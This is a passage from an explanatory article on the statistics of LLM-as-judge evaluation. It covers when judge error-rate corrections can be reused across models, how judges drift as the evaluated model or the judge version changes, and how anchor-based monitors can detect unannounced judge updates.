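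One reason is that J combines two error rates, and changes in them can cancel. Suppose the running example's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 13% on a new model, each 5 points higher than before. J is still 0.77, but the borrowed correction gives an estimate of 16.5% when the true failure rate is 10%. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. That gap is well outside sampling error, but the FPR was also lower on Gemma 3's answers, so the difference in J was not clearly different from zero. Fiedler also advises reporting both error rates for each model. Comparing both rates would have exposed the mismatch in engineering and in the mathematics comparison with Mistral Large, but not in the other two misses.

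The other reason is sample size. With 200 paired labels from each of two models that fail 10% of the time, the interval is about ±0.23 for the difference in J and about ±5.6 points for the difference in FPR. A real FPR difference of 5.6 points would bias the borrowed estimate by 6.6 points, more than the 5.7-point bias of the uncorrected judge.

The checks also require human labels for every model's outputs, which reuse was meant to avoid. Fiedler suggests that once an evaluator has shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a correction. A model outside that set would need its own check.

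A more direct check tests the corrected estimate itself. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use one model's outputs to learn how to predict a reference label from the judge's score, then use the same relationship to predict labels for other models' outputs. With a yes-or-no judge, this means reusing the first model's failure rates among flagged and passed outputs. Those rates change with the overall failure rate, so in the earlier example the method would give 18.4% for a model that fails 10% of the time. To catch such errors, they label a small sample from each new model and test whether the average prediction matches the average label. If it does not, they recalibrate or decline to report a rate.

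Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Predictions learned from a base model passed the test for a near-copy of it, a premium model and a version with a different prompt, but failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, where they were too high by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well the method predicts human labels. The test also checks only the average error, so errors in different groups of outputs can cancel. When that matters, they suggest repeating the test within bands of the judge's score.

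A small sample is likely to detect only large errors. With 50 fresh labels, this test would detect the 8.4-point error in the example about two-thirds of the time, but a 3-point error only about one time in seven.

The evaluator could instead use the fresh labels directly in the tuned estimator. With 50 fresh labels, its standard error in the running example is about 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for inversion with the early version's 200 labels. Borrowing is then more accurate only if its bias is below about 2.6 points, which requires the judge's FPR on the two models to match within about 2.2 points. With 200 fresh labels, the tuned estimator has a standard error of 1.7 points and is more accurate than borrowing the 200 old labels, even if the judge's error rates on the two models match exactly. Borrowing therefore makes most sense when the evaluator has many old labels, few or no new ones,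 and a good judge.

### When the evaluated model changes

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that judges can become less reliable as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, they trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to choose the correct one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell for all three judge models and all three training methods. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points.

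The experiment measured how often judges chose the better of two answers, so it does not show how much the TPR or FPR would change. It also tested small judges trained for the task, which may adapt less well than a leading general-purpose model. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, which suggests that changing the prompts can matter as well as changing the model. In safety testing, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on those of other models.

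### When the judge changes

An update to the judge can also invalidate old error rates. If an update raised the running example's FPR from 8% to 12%, an evaluator who kept using the old figure would estimate a true failure rate of 10% as 14.7%, and might conclude that the model had got worse.

Recent studies find that such changes are common and hard to predict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer judges, including successive versions of Claude Sonnet, on student essays. All five changes made scoring harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and four also changed how closely the scores agreed with human ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of conference submissions by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between versions of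 one model and 53 between versions of the other, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

Newer judges can be more lenient than the ones they replace. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three judge updates on research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one, while the new Gemma judge was harsher on specially chosen examples but not clearly harsher on the wider set. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A judge like that can have a J close to zero, and no correction can recover information missing from its scores. The same version still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so a judge that works on one task may need a separate check on another.

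Upgrading the judge doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax. They found a robust gain only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

A change of judge is easier to handle than a change of evaluated model, because the old human labels remain valid. As Fiedler notes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the outputs that people have already graded and measure its error rates again. In the running example, this takes 200 more judge verdicts. Zhang and Yang propose a similar audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The audit checks, in order, whether the scores have collapsed to a few values, whether the ranking of the items has changed, and whether a simple adjustment would be enough.

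Noticing an update that the provider has not announced is harder. Sunkavalli found that regularly re-scoring 20 fixed essays would catch four of the five version changes, while the smallest change would need about 100 essays. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous monitor that mixes new outputs with a fixed set of human-labelled ones, called anchors. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

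Li tested the monitor by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed average scores by at most about 7 points out of 100. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new outputs, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new outputs, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each task. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score is no substitute, because on chatbot answers it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

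Anchors cannot show whether an unchanged judge makes different mistakes on a new model's outputs. Anchors come from older models, so their scores would stay the same even if the judge's error rates on the new model differed from the borrowed ones. Detecting that difference requires human labels on the new model's outputs.
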